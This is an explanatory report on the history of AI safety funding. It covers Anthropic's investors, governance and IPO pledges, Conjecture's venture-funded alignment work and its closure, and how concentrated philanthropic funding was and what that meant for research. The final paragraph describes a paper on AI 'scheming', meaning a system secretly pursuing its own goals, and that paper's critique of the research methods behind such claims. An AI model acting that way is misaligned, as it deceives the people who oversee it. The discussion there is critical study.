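Anthropic's early conduct gives this reply some support. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Holding back was easier when Anthropic had a few dozen staff, $580m of new money and investors who also worried about AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan was to use AI to build better AI.

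A month later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was longer than Mowshowitz had expected, but short compared with the years Anthropic had spent becoming a leading developer. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google, they might have sped up AI there instead. Nobody knows how much of the acceleration was due to Anthropic.

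### Who bought the shares

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount | $124m | $580m |
| Led by | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other named investors | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, is a foundation with ties to effective altruism. Ellison and Singh worked with Bankman-Fried and donated to the FTX Future Fund. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is the clearest example of an ordinary investor. It is uncertain whether McClave had any connection with the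 movement.

Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid, so the share from people tied to effective altruism is an estimate. Bankman-Fried's $500m was 71 per cent of the two rounds. Of the other named investors in the second round, only McClave might not belong to the same circle. If people and organisations in that circle paid between half and nine-tenths of the first round, and between half and all of the second round's remaining $80m, their share of the $704m total would be between 86 and 98 per cent. Investors outside the circle would have paid between $12m and $102m.

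These numbers depend on a loose definition of a tie to effective altruism, which includes Tallinn even though his fund is formally separate from the movement. Excluding him would change the total little, because Bankman-Fried's investment was much larger.

It is also unclear how much the investors wanted to do good and how much they wanted a profit. Bankman-Fried invested $500m in Anthropic's shares, about 15 times what the Future Fund awarded to AI safety. He could hope to get that money back, so the investment does not mean he would have donated as much to a nonprofit doing the same research.

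Anthropic's investors changed quickly after 2022. The round that Spark led valued the company at $5bn, according to Forbes, and Amazon and Google later became major shareholders.

### How much of the money was for safety

The main known grants and gifts for AI safety in 2021 and 2022 came to about $226m. Open Philanthropy awarded $155m and the Future Fund $32m. The total also includes $19m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, roughly half of what it recommended, and $20m from two large cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI. Smaller donors and the Future of Life Institute's new grant programme might bring the total to $250m. Anthropic raised $704m, about three times as much. If half of the grants paid for alignment research, Anthropic raised about six times as much as all grant-funded alignment researchers combined.

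Adding the $704m to the grants would greatly overstate spending on safety. Anthropic did not spend all of the money in the years it received it, and much of what it spent went on computers and on making its models more capable. In April 2022 it had about 40 staff. At $600,000 each, a typical estimate for a researcher at such a company, they would have cost $24m a year, and the second round would have paid for them for 24 years. The founders clearly had other uses for the money, and Anthropic said it would build "large-scale experimental infrastructure".

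Even complete accounts would not show how much of Anthropic's spending counts as safety research, because the same researchers and computers may serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a chatbot to be helpful and harmless makes it less likely to give dangerous advice, but also makes it easier to sell.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* avoids this problem by estimating what Anthropic's safety team would cost if it were a nonprofit. McAleese multiplies the number of safety researchers by the cost of employing each one. He guesses that between 10 and 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees worked on safety, with a median salary of $360,000 and a total cost of about $600,000 each. The resulting estimate is between $6.2m and $32m a year.

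That estimate is reasonable for about 2023 but probably too high for 2022, when 40 safety researchers would have been the entire company. It may also allow too little for computing. McAleese usually doubles the salary, which would give $720,000 per researcher instead of $600,000, and Redwood Research's ratio of total spending to wages (3.3) would give a total of $12m to $48m a year. The biggest uncertainty in both cases is the size of the team, which outsiders can only guess.

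A company safety budget of $20m would still have been large for the field, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in 2022.

### What the investors got

Anthropic's investors received shares they could later sell, without the profit cap OpenAI had set in 2019. They did not necessarily get any control. Dario Amodei later said he had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

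Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This allows them to give up some profit for safety but does not specify how much. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

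In 2023, Anthropic created a stronger safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their power to choose directors grew in stages until they could elect a majority of the board. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson, who then ran the American arm of Effective Ventures. Because the Trust came after the first two funding rounds, investors in 2021 and 2022 had to rely largely on the founders.

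Anthropic had divided power among five classes of shares by the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Held by | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
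| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders can outvote all the other shareholders on general matters, even if they sell most of their ordinary shares. The Trust can still choose most of the board, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who care only about profit, but much less so from the founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock themselves, if they want to take too large a risk.

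The early donors kept little formal power. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. According to Forbes, the only investor with a board seat in 2026 was Razavi of Spark.

### What happened to the early stakes

Bankman-Fried's shares passed to the managers of FTX's bankrupt estate, who had to sell them to repay its creditors. They sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884m and the rest a few months later for about $450m. The sales raised roughly $1.3bn in total, 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid, but none of it was left for charity. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the holding at about 8 per cent of the company, but mistakenly says the estate sold all of it to institutional buyers for $884m.

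The shares would have been worth far more if the estate had kept them. Anthropic was worth about $1.5tn at its listing, so if later share issues had reduced the 8 per cent to 2 per cent (an invented figure), the stake would have been worth $30bn. But the estate could not have known this in 2024, and it would have been wrong to make FTX's customers wait for their money while it gambled on one company.

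Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake in Anthropic worth about $500m into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, the profits should go to charity, and he has less to gain personally from Anthropic's success. The philanthropy he finances still gains when the shares rise, so a funder whose grantees study and criticise AI companies still has a conflict of interest.

Anthropic shares made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz. His published pledge for 2020 to 2024 depended on the price of ether, so it did not commit him to giving away any gains from Anthropic. He has given large sums anyway, including after the pledge ended.

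Tallinn, who helped to start Anthropic by leading its first funding round, has also called for governments to halt the work that made his shares valuable. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people did not keep AI under control. AI was helping to build more AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop". *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he would allow companies to keep using their existing models during a moratorium. A halt would probably cut the value of his own stake, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interest.

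### What the stock-market listing means for donations

Anthropic raised $81.3bn in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. At that price, its employees' options and other stock were worth nearly $250bn, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), so some of this wealth is likely to go to causes the movement supports.

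*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the main commitments. The first three values in the table are based on an assumed share price of about $95, and the last is based on the offer price of $83.

| Source | Value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | Holds 5% of the company; no timetable for giving it away |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23bn | Mostly locked until spring 2027 |
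| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $53bn | Up to three shares for each one pledged |
| Founders' pledge | $112bn | 80% of their shares; not legally binding |

With Anthropic's match, an early employee who pledges $1m in shares can direct $4m to charity, and a newer employee can direct $2m for the same pledge. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost, which Anthropic records as an expense.

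All these figures move with the share price. The first three commitments were worth about $156bn at $95 a share but $136bn at the offer price, a $20bn difference that is within the range of the first few days' trading. The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic describes their pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. They may have to wait up to a year to sell, compared with up to 180 days for most other holders. Employees who put their shares into donor-advised funds have no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

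The table does not include anything that Tallinn or Moskovitz might give from their own stakes.

Alignment research will have to compete for this money with many other causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities in fields from global health to animal welfare preparing to ask for it. But even 1% of the $136bn would be $1.36bn, more than four times what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety from 2015 through 2022. Much of that money would come from people whose fortunes depend on Anthropic, and some of the researchers who received it would be studying whether Anthropic's models are safe.

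## Conjecture: an alignment company on venture capital, 2022

Conjecture, a small company in London, used investors' money to do alignment research and planned to sell software to fund more of it. It raised about $10m in 2022, slightly less than Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research in one grant that August. Its founders, like Anthropic's a year earlier, expected investors to offer more money than grantmakers could. Conjecture never raised nearly as much as Anthropic, and it shut down in 2026.

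Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in late 2021 and announced it in April 2022. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on a chat server in 2020 and set out to build a free equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of Conjecture's early staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers. One of them, Adam Shimi, had spent a year working on alignment with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

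The investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the investor Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, also invested, as did Sam Bankman-Fried and Arthur Breitman, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Tezos. (Alfour had run a company that developed software for Tezos.)

### Why the founders preferred investors

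When Conjecture took questions on LessWrong on 9 and 10 April 2022, one reader asked why it needed products or outside investors when donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money. The founders replied that they had wanted at least $10m as soon as possible. They thought grantmakers were good at small and medium-sized grants but had little interest in giving that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. They had also found that grants came with more hurdles and "strings attached" than venture capital, and they expected grant funding to be harder to scale up. They also wanted to keep control.

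Conjecture's founders had reason to doubt that they would get $10m in grants. Few organisations received that much, and only Open Philanthropy regularly made such large grants. Its first grant to the Alignment Research Center was only $265,000, although the center's founder, Paul Christiano, had a much stronger research record than anyone at Conjecture. But Redwood, which was also new and mostly hired people with no background in machine learning research, got two grants of about $10m each from Open Philanthropy in less than a year, the first at about the time Conjecture was getting started.

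The founders did not say which conditions they objected to. Redwood's two grants were for general support, as were nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, so they came with few formal conditions. But applying could take a lot of work, as MIRI found in 2016. Conjecture's investors may have asked fewer questions, but they received about a third of the company. If they paid $10m for that third, they valued Conjecture at about $30m. They would profit only if that value rose, whereas Redwood owed its funder no financial return.

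The founders were right that grants could not yet pay for their plan. They wanted to be able to use $1bn within five years to set up many small teams, each with its own approach to alignment. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on the whole field did not approach $1bn until 2026. But by then Conjecture had raised only about $25m from investors.

Control was a better reason to start a company, because a nonprofit has no owners and its board can usually dismiss its founders. Conjecture's founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and told investors they never intended to give up control. Leahy was the only board member and would have three votes if others joined.

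This arrangement protected the founders from investors, but nobody could restrain the founders. A reader asked what would keep Conjecture acting in humanity's interests if it were the first to build a powerful, aligned AI. Leahy answered that there was no reliable way to guarantee this, and pointed to his past conduct. One partial safeguard would have been to transfer voting power to an independent board once the company reached a certain value.

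Conjecture did not rule out philanthropic money, and said that a contract from Open Philanthropy and FTX for $200m a year of alignment work would change its strategy. The two funders awarded about $105m to the entire AI safety field in 2022, so Conjecture was close to saying that no realistic offer would be enough. When another reader offered to donate between $100,000 and $1m, Conjecture asked to discuss it in private.

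Conjecture raised money from investors but still depended partly on the movement's donors. The Future Fund did not exist when the founders began looking for money, but by the time Conjecture launched, Bankman-Fried was both an investor in the company and the movement's newest large donor. In August 2022 Conjecture was discussing its plans with the fund's staff and about 15 of its regrantors. When FTX failed three months later, Conjecture lost a possible source of both investment and grants. It probably faced less risk of repayment demands than the grantees did, because it had given shares in exchange for the money. FTX's managers could sell such shares, as they did with the Anthropic stake.

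### Software to pay for research

Conjecture planned to spend its first few months building infrastructure and its own language models. It would then test several online subscription software products and develop the most popular. The product teams would use the models through an internal interface, so they would rarely need help from the machine learning engineers.

Readers worried that building products would take people away from alignment, and that profitable products would make other companies race harder. Conjecture replied that its product teams would be largely separate and would earn money for research it could not otherwise afford. On racing, it said that existing AI was good enough for an enormous number of new products, so Conjecture would only need to keep up with progress, without advancing the state of the art, and there was room for many companies to do the same.

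Conjecture admitted that it had no reliable way to convince other AI companies that it was not racing them. Its website had made this harder by describing it as "an artificial general intelligence company". The founders called the wording "overzealous" and promised to change it.

Keeping up may not have been enough to make money. If Conjecture found a popular product, a competitor could copy it and run the copy on a better model, such as one rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to build a better model itself, which it had promised not to do, or rent one and help pay for OpenAI's research. It could avoid this choice only with a product that was hard to copy or did not benefit much from a better model.

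Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, turned recordings into text. It came out in early 2023, when several companies already sold similar services and OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, was free to anyone. By that June, outside critics estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff, roughly seven of 22, worked on products. Investors probably would not have funded the other 15 without a plan to make money, but Redwood had raised more money without any product.

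### What the research achieved

Conjecture's most influential work was in interpretability. A single unit inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the network is doing. Conjecture's researchers tried to separate these things with a "sparse autoencoder", a second, simpler network that learns to reproduce the first one's internal signals from a long list of features. It is penalised for using many features at once, so it tends to describe each signal with just a few, and a person can often recognise what one of these features represents.

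In *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, a review of their own work, former Conjecture staff member Beren (2026) takes some credit for having "helped start the SAE [sparse autoencoder] boom" while at the company. This is a participant's account, but another alignment researcher knew several independent researchers who had switched to sparse autoencoders because of Conjecture's early results.

Conjecture's theory that language models simulate the characters and processes in their training text helped many newcomers, but more experienced researchers said they already thought along similar lines. Shimi ran an incubator for people with new ideas about alignment, but later concluded that it had not met its goals.

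In late 2022 Conjecture moved from interpretability to a new plan called cognitive emulation. Leahy and his colleagues were dissatisfied with their results and thought they had found something better. Investors do not seem to have demanded the change. Many of the company's interpretability researchers then left, including Lee Sharkey, who led the work on sparse autoencoders.

### The critique of 2023

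In June 2023 anonymous authors published a long critique of Conjecture on effective altruism's main forum. They advised alignment researchers to work almost anywhere else in the field, and funders to give Conjecture nothing more until it improved. They thought all of its published research combined would fall short of a workshop paper, a relatively easy kind of publication in machine learning. In their view, Redwood had done better work with a similar budget and level of experience.

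The critics also thought that Conjecture had grown too fast, from four people in late 2021 to at least 22, before finding a line of research worth expanding. A start-up that grows too early can see that customers aren't buying, but an alignment group may go on for years without knowing that its approach is wrong. Hiring more people to pursue that approach also makes it harder to change.

Another alignment researcher defended Conjecture's approach as hits-based, the term Karnofsky used for Open Philanthropy's grants, and said the company had responded well to early failures by trying new ideas about every two weeks. This is a fair defence of a group's first year, but the same defence could be made of any group that never succeeded, and $10m is a lot to spend before looking for signs of progress. The researcher also valued the interpretability work more highly than the critics did, and Beren's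 account of its later popularity supports that view.

A more serious allegation was that Leahy stressed products to investors and safety to alignment researchers. The critics did not name their sources, so readers could not check this. The researcher who defended Conjecture had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about the risk of human extinction. Both accounts could be accurate if he emphasised different things at different meetings. Conjecture's concern with safety was public knowledge. Plural, a venture capital firm that invested through Ian Hogarth, described alignment as a major unsolved problem that would require scientific breakthroughs.

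Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. It also complained that most of the content came from its confidential discussions with the Future Fund and the regrantors. The critics replied that more than 90 per cent came from public information and their own opinions.

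Conjecture mainly replied that the critics had misunderstood the race to build advanced AI. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors were making them. OpenAI's history gives this some support, since its founders had the goal before they had any investors. But the critics also worried that Conjecture would soon need more money, and that investors would want evidence that it could make a profit.

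### Ten million dollars or twenty-five

The critics put Conjecture's 2022 funding at roughly $10m. They knew of no later rounds but thought there might have been some. Rocketlist's *Conjecture*, a job-listing page, gives a total of $25m without a date or a source. Both figures could be right if Conjecture raised about $15m that the critics did not know about, most likely after their critique. Plural may have invested part of that $15m, since Conjecture did not name it among its investors in April 2022, though that list was incomplete. For 2022 alone, $10m is the safer figure.

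If each employee cost an assumed $250,000 a year, including computing, 22 people would have spent that $10m in less than two years. Conjecture tried to raise a second large round from investors connected to effective altruism so that it could concentrate on alignment research. That effort mostly failed, and the movement's grantmakers gave it much less than it asked for or nothing. Although its founders still had full control, Conjecture then turned back to ordinary venture capital and put more effort into products.

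### From cognitive emulation to closure

By February 2024 Conjecture had 20 staff and its first business customers. In an anniversary post, *Conjecture*, Leahy (2024) wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked and that it was now "all in" on cognitive emulation. It had also narrowed its goal from alignment to control, or getting an AI system to do exactly what people tell it and nothing else.

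Cognitive emulation breaks a task into small steps like those a person would take. A mixture of language models and ordinary software carries out each step, and people can check the steps separately. The steps must be very reliable. If a system got each one right 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), it would complete ten steps in a row only about 60 per cent of the time, and 100 steps less than 1 per cent. Leahy said that Conjecture's systems could perform the basic steps "with perfect accuracy", but gave no test results.

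Leahy argued that businesses wanted the same reliability that would make AI safe. If so, Conjecture no longer had to choose between research and products. But it had also given up the separation between product teams and researchers that it promised in 2022. If customers did not buy the software, the research would lose its funding.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy said it ended after a change of product strategy. Leahy became the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

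### Smaller companies

Ought, by contrast, developed Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a nonprofit with grants, and turned it into a separate company only in 2023. Donors had therefore paid for the riskiest stage, and investors could see a working product with users before they put in any money. Coordinal, founded in 2024 by graduates of an alignment training programme, spent much of early 2025 applying for grants without success. It therefore turned to investors, and raised $125,000 from one in exchange for a right to future shares. Its founders used AI agents to automate research. In early 2026, when the company was already winding down, they spent about $30,000 on computing in a month to improve their results on a standard test.

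## How concentrated the funding was and what that did to research

Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the philanthropic money for AI safety from 2019 to 2022. Funding was roughly as concentrated as if two equal funders had paid for everything. Funders clearly influenced which topics researchers worked on, and many researchers were friends or former colleagues of the people who paid them. There is much less evidence that this made the research worse or kept critics quiet.

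### Each funder's share

The amounts are in millions of dollars, with each funder's share of the year's total in brackets.

| Funder | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 61–73 (91–92%) | 10–22 (56–74%) | 82 (70%) | 73 (61%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1 (1%) | 3 (9–15%) | 10 (8%) | 9 (8%) |
| FTX Future Fund | – | – | – | 32 (27%) |
| MIRI's anonymous investor | – | – | 16 (13%) | – |
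| Vitalik Buterin's gift to MIRI | – | – | 4 (4%) | – |
| Everyone else | 5 (6–7%) | 5 (17–28%) | 5 (4%) | 5 (4%) |
| **HHI** | 0.83–0.85 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| **Equal funders** | 1.2 | 1.8–2.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Open Philanthropy's totals for 2019 and 2020 are ranges because its figure of $84m covers 2018 to 2020 together. Known grants account for at least $61m in 2019 and $10m in 2020, and another $12m could belong to any of the three years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spent about half its money on AI safety, so the table includes half of each year's grants. The $5m for everyone else is a rough estimate for academics, small donors and the Long-Term Future Fund's own supporters. All figures end at December 2022.

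The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure competition between companies, turns the shares into one number. It adds up their squares, so one large funder counts for much more than several small ones. A single funder would give an index of 1, and four equal funders would give 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal funders. For 2022, when the total was $119m, the calculation is:

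(73 ÷ 119)² + (32 ÷ 119)² + (9 ÷ 119)² = 0.376 + 0.072 + 0.006 = 0.454

1 ÷ 0.454 = 2.2 equal funders

The other $5m came from many donors, whose squared shares are close to zero.

The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18. The index for every year in the table is far above that. Unlike a dominant company, which can overcharge its customers, a dominant funder can decide which ideas go untried, so the comparison is limited.

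Funding looked more diverse in 2022 than in 2021 only because of FTX. Without the Future Fund's $32m, the concentration index for 2022 would be 0.71, equivalent to 1.4 funders of equal size. Much of that $32m either never arrived or went back to FTX's creditors.

The grants database Trace lists over 700 funders of AI safety and related work since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*, but most of them must have added little to the total. The number of funders therefore hides how concentrated the funding was.

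### What changes the answer

| Calculation for 2022 | HHI | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Count the Long-Term Future Fund's regrants twice | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Leave out Open Philanthropy's policy grants | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Add Open Philanthropy's grants for building the movement | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Add safety work at AI companies | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Add the highest estimate for academic research | 0.19 | 5.2 |

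Regrants barely affect the totals because the sums are small. Open Philanthropy supplied perhaps $2m of what the Long-Term Future Fund spent on AI safety in 2022. Anyone removing money that was counted twice still has to decide whose total to reduce. For effective altruism as a whole, Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* subtracted duplicated grants from Open Philanthropy's total, which credits whoever chose the recipient. An earlier compilation subtracted them from GiveWell's total, which credits whoever supplied the money.

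That choice matters more for the Future Fund, whose outside regrantors had chosen 55 per cent of its AI grants by value in June 2022. If they chose the same proportion of the full $32m, counting each regrantor as a separate funder raises the equivalent number for 2022 from 2.2 to 2.5, although all the regrantors lost their budgets on the same day.

Removing Open Philanthropy's policy grants raises the number from 2.2 to 2.6 only if the other funders paid for no policy work. If they spent the same proportion of their money on it as Open Philanthropy did, the number stays at 2.2. Without a single policy grant, the $55m for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the 2019 number would have been between 1.8 and 3.9 instead of 1.2.

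Spreading large grants over the years they were meant to cover makes funding look less concentrated in 2019 and more concentrated in 2020. The grant to CSET covered five years, and a third of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI belongs to 2019. With both grants spread out, the equivalent number is 1.3 to 1.5 for 2019 and 1.5 to 1.8 for 2020. Leaving out the OpenAI grant raises the 2019 figure to between 1.5 and 1.8.

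Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* values the safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at about $32m a year. Counting these companies as funders, and dividing the $32m among them in proportion to the midpoint of each company's estimated range, gives the equivalent of 3.4 equal funders. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies had supplied most of Anthropic's money, and crediting him with Anthropic's safety work as well as the Future Fund's grants lowers the number to 3.0.

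How concentrated the funding looks depends most on academic research, whose value is also the least certain. McAleese's highest estimate, $64m a year, includes academics with no connection to effective altruism, but the best guess is only about $1m. One argument for including these academics is that universities do a great deal of related work, such as making AI systems more transparent or reliable. Even steeply discounted for relevance, that work might be worth as much as everything the movement paid for. If ordinary work on reliability will help to align powerful systems, the field was much less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

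A larger field would depend less on a donor of this size. Philanthropists gave $9bn to $15bn to reduce climate risk in 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024, $63.6m, would have been less than 1 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving also estimates that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies $450m to $750m for AI safety, at least four times McAleese's total for the year. The two must be using very different definitions.

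### How much each organisation relied on one donor

A field can have one dominant funder while some of its organisations depend on a different one. The funding shares for MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI come from tax filings and payment records. The other shares are based only on awards from each organisation's main known funders, so they overstate dependence by leaving out smaller donors.

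| Organisation | Period | Largest source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2020 | Open Philanthropy | 57–64% of contributions |
| MIRI | 2021 | Anonymous investor | 61% of contributions |
| Future of Life Institute | 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 99% of contributions |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | 2016–2020 | Elon Musk | 29% of donations |
| Redwood Research | 2021–2022 | Open Philanthropy | 94% of awards from two funders |
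| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | FTX Future Fund | 56% of awards from two funders |
| Alignment Research Center | 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 44% of awards from three funders |

Most of these organisations got more than half of their known funding from one source, but Open Philanthropy was the largest source for only two of them. The Center for AI Safety's largest funder went bankrupt within months. Of the three recipients measured by awards, the Alignment Research Center had the most even split between funders, and it could afford to return its FTX money.

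Getting a high share of funding from one source is less worrying when the organisation already has the money. MIRI ended 2021 with more than five times what it spent in 2022, and its anonymous investor could not threaten to withhold the next instalment. Redwood received its money in two large grants less than a year apart and would soon need another, so its main funder's opinion mattered much more.

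### Whether donors narrowed the research

Open Philanthropy steered researchers towards particular subjects. It chose four topics in advance for its deep learning competition, which accounted for 45 per cent of its spending on technical research in 2022. Professors who applied had to propose projects within those topics.

Donors can steer a field without narrowing it. The four topics are broad, and few other funders were paying academics to work on them as a way of preventing catastrophe. To show that donors narrowed the agenda, a critic would need to find promising research that people abandoned, or never started, because the donors disliked it.

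Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a related complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a trained network produces its answers. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed that surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders "and associated grantmakers". Specialists in language processing have also complained that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

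Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both work on interpretability, explained its popularity more light-heartedly in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

These are well-informed opinions, but they don't separate the grantmakers' influence from other causes. Anthropic and DeepMind paid for interpretability research with their own money, and Conjecture used venture capital. Many researchers also found interpretability promising. Hendrycks knows the field well, but his centre competes for grants with the people he criticises.

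The small number of mentors could have narrowed the field even if it had had many independent funders, because beginners would have worked on whatever the available mentors knew about. SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had 460 applicants in summer 2023 and accepted about 60. McAleese notes that the programme cost less than $1m, so a lack of money probably didn't keep most applicants out. There may have been too few experienced researchers to supervise more.

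Donors also supported research they had doubts about. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its largest grant after most of its advisers had been unimpressed by MIRI's mathematics, and under SFF's process one enthusiastic assessor could get a project funded. In 2021, two cryptocurrency holders gave MIRI about $20m, twice what SFF's assessors recommended for all of AI safety that year. A shortage of money does not explain why MIRI made so little progress, although its approach was unfashionable among machine learning researchers.

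The better evidence that concentrating the funding hurt research comes from Coefficient Giving, the main funder. It admits that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and said in 2025 that it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for such work in the meantime. That fund began in 2023, so before then fewer donors could correct the mistake.

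The funder made this admission while appealing to new donors, so it had an obvious reason to say that more were needed. Still, funders rarely name their own mistakes, and this one affected how much alignment research was done. The funder's slowness would have mattered less if there had been several funders of similar size.

Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This is partly because Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers think are outstanding. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy might be a poor fit for it. The estimate is Coefficient Giving's own, but it suggests that one foundation's preferences left good projects without money. The clearest cases are in policy, where a group's choice of donors affects who will listen to it.

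### Friends, colleagues and outside review

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), published in the internet-studies journal *First Monday*, examines how people in AI safety maintain a community with its own values and methods. It covers four parts of that community: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other.

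Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce the risks from AI, and gets a job building language models. In their spare time, they read safety papers posted on the same forums. At every stage, the student relies on the same people's judgment about which problems matter.

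Grants can strengthen this process. For instance, when the FTX Future Fund offered $50,000 for finding hidden flaws in neural networks, it attracted people to the field and told them which problem was worth solving. Ahmed and colleagues think the Future Fund's grants strengthened the movement and increased its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

Their study explains how a shared outlook could spread, but it does not test whether the outlook is wrong or whether donors caused it. It describes AI safety in detail and, by design, covers neighbouring groups only briefly, such as researchers who study the present-day harms of AI, so it cannot establish that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Many of AI safety's ideas are also older than the large grants. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about them when MIRI still relied on small donations.

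Mainstream computer science may have a similar problem. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal's special issue, argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what the field can publish. Hendrix (2024) quotes the passage in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. A researcher who left the movement's forums for an ordinary university department might therefore still be subject to the preferences of rich men, though a different group of them.

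The personal connections are easy to document. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. According to Transformer, METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and leading AI companies. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy disclosed similar connections when it funded OpenAI.

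Such connections can unintentionally put outsiders at a disadvantage. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger's application meant extra work: "Well, now I have to vet you." A busy grantmaker has the same reason to prefer people they already know. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in mainstream venues, including that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

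In a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, researchers described how this could affect results. They compared some of the research with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. They pointed out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group that already expected dangerous AI soon. They took the risk seriously and wanted more careful experiments. Their warning is more about researchers' beliefs than their funding, but a donor who shares those beliefs is unlikely to ask for a stricter test.

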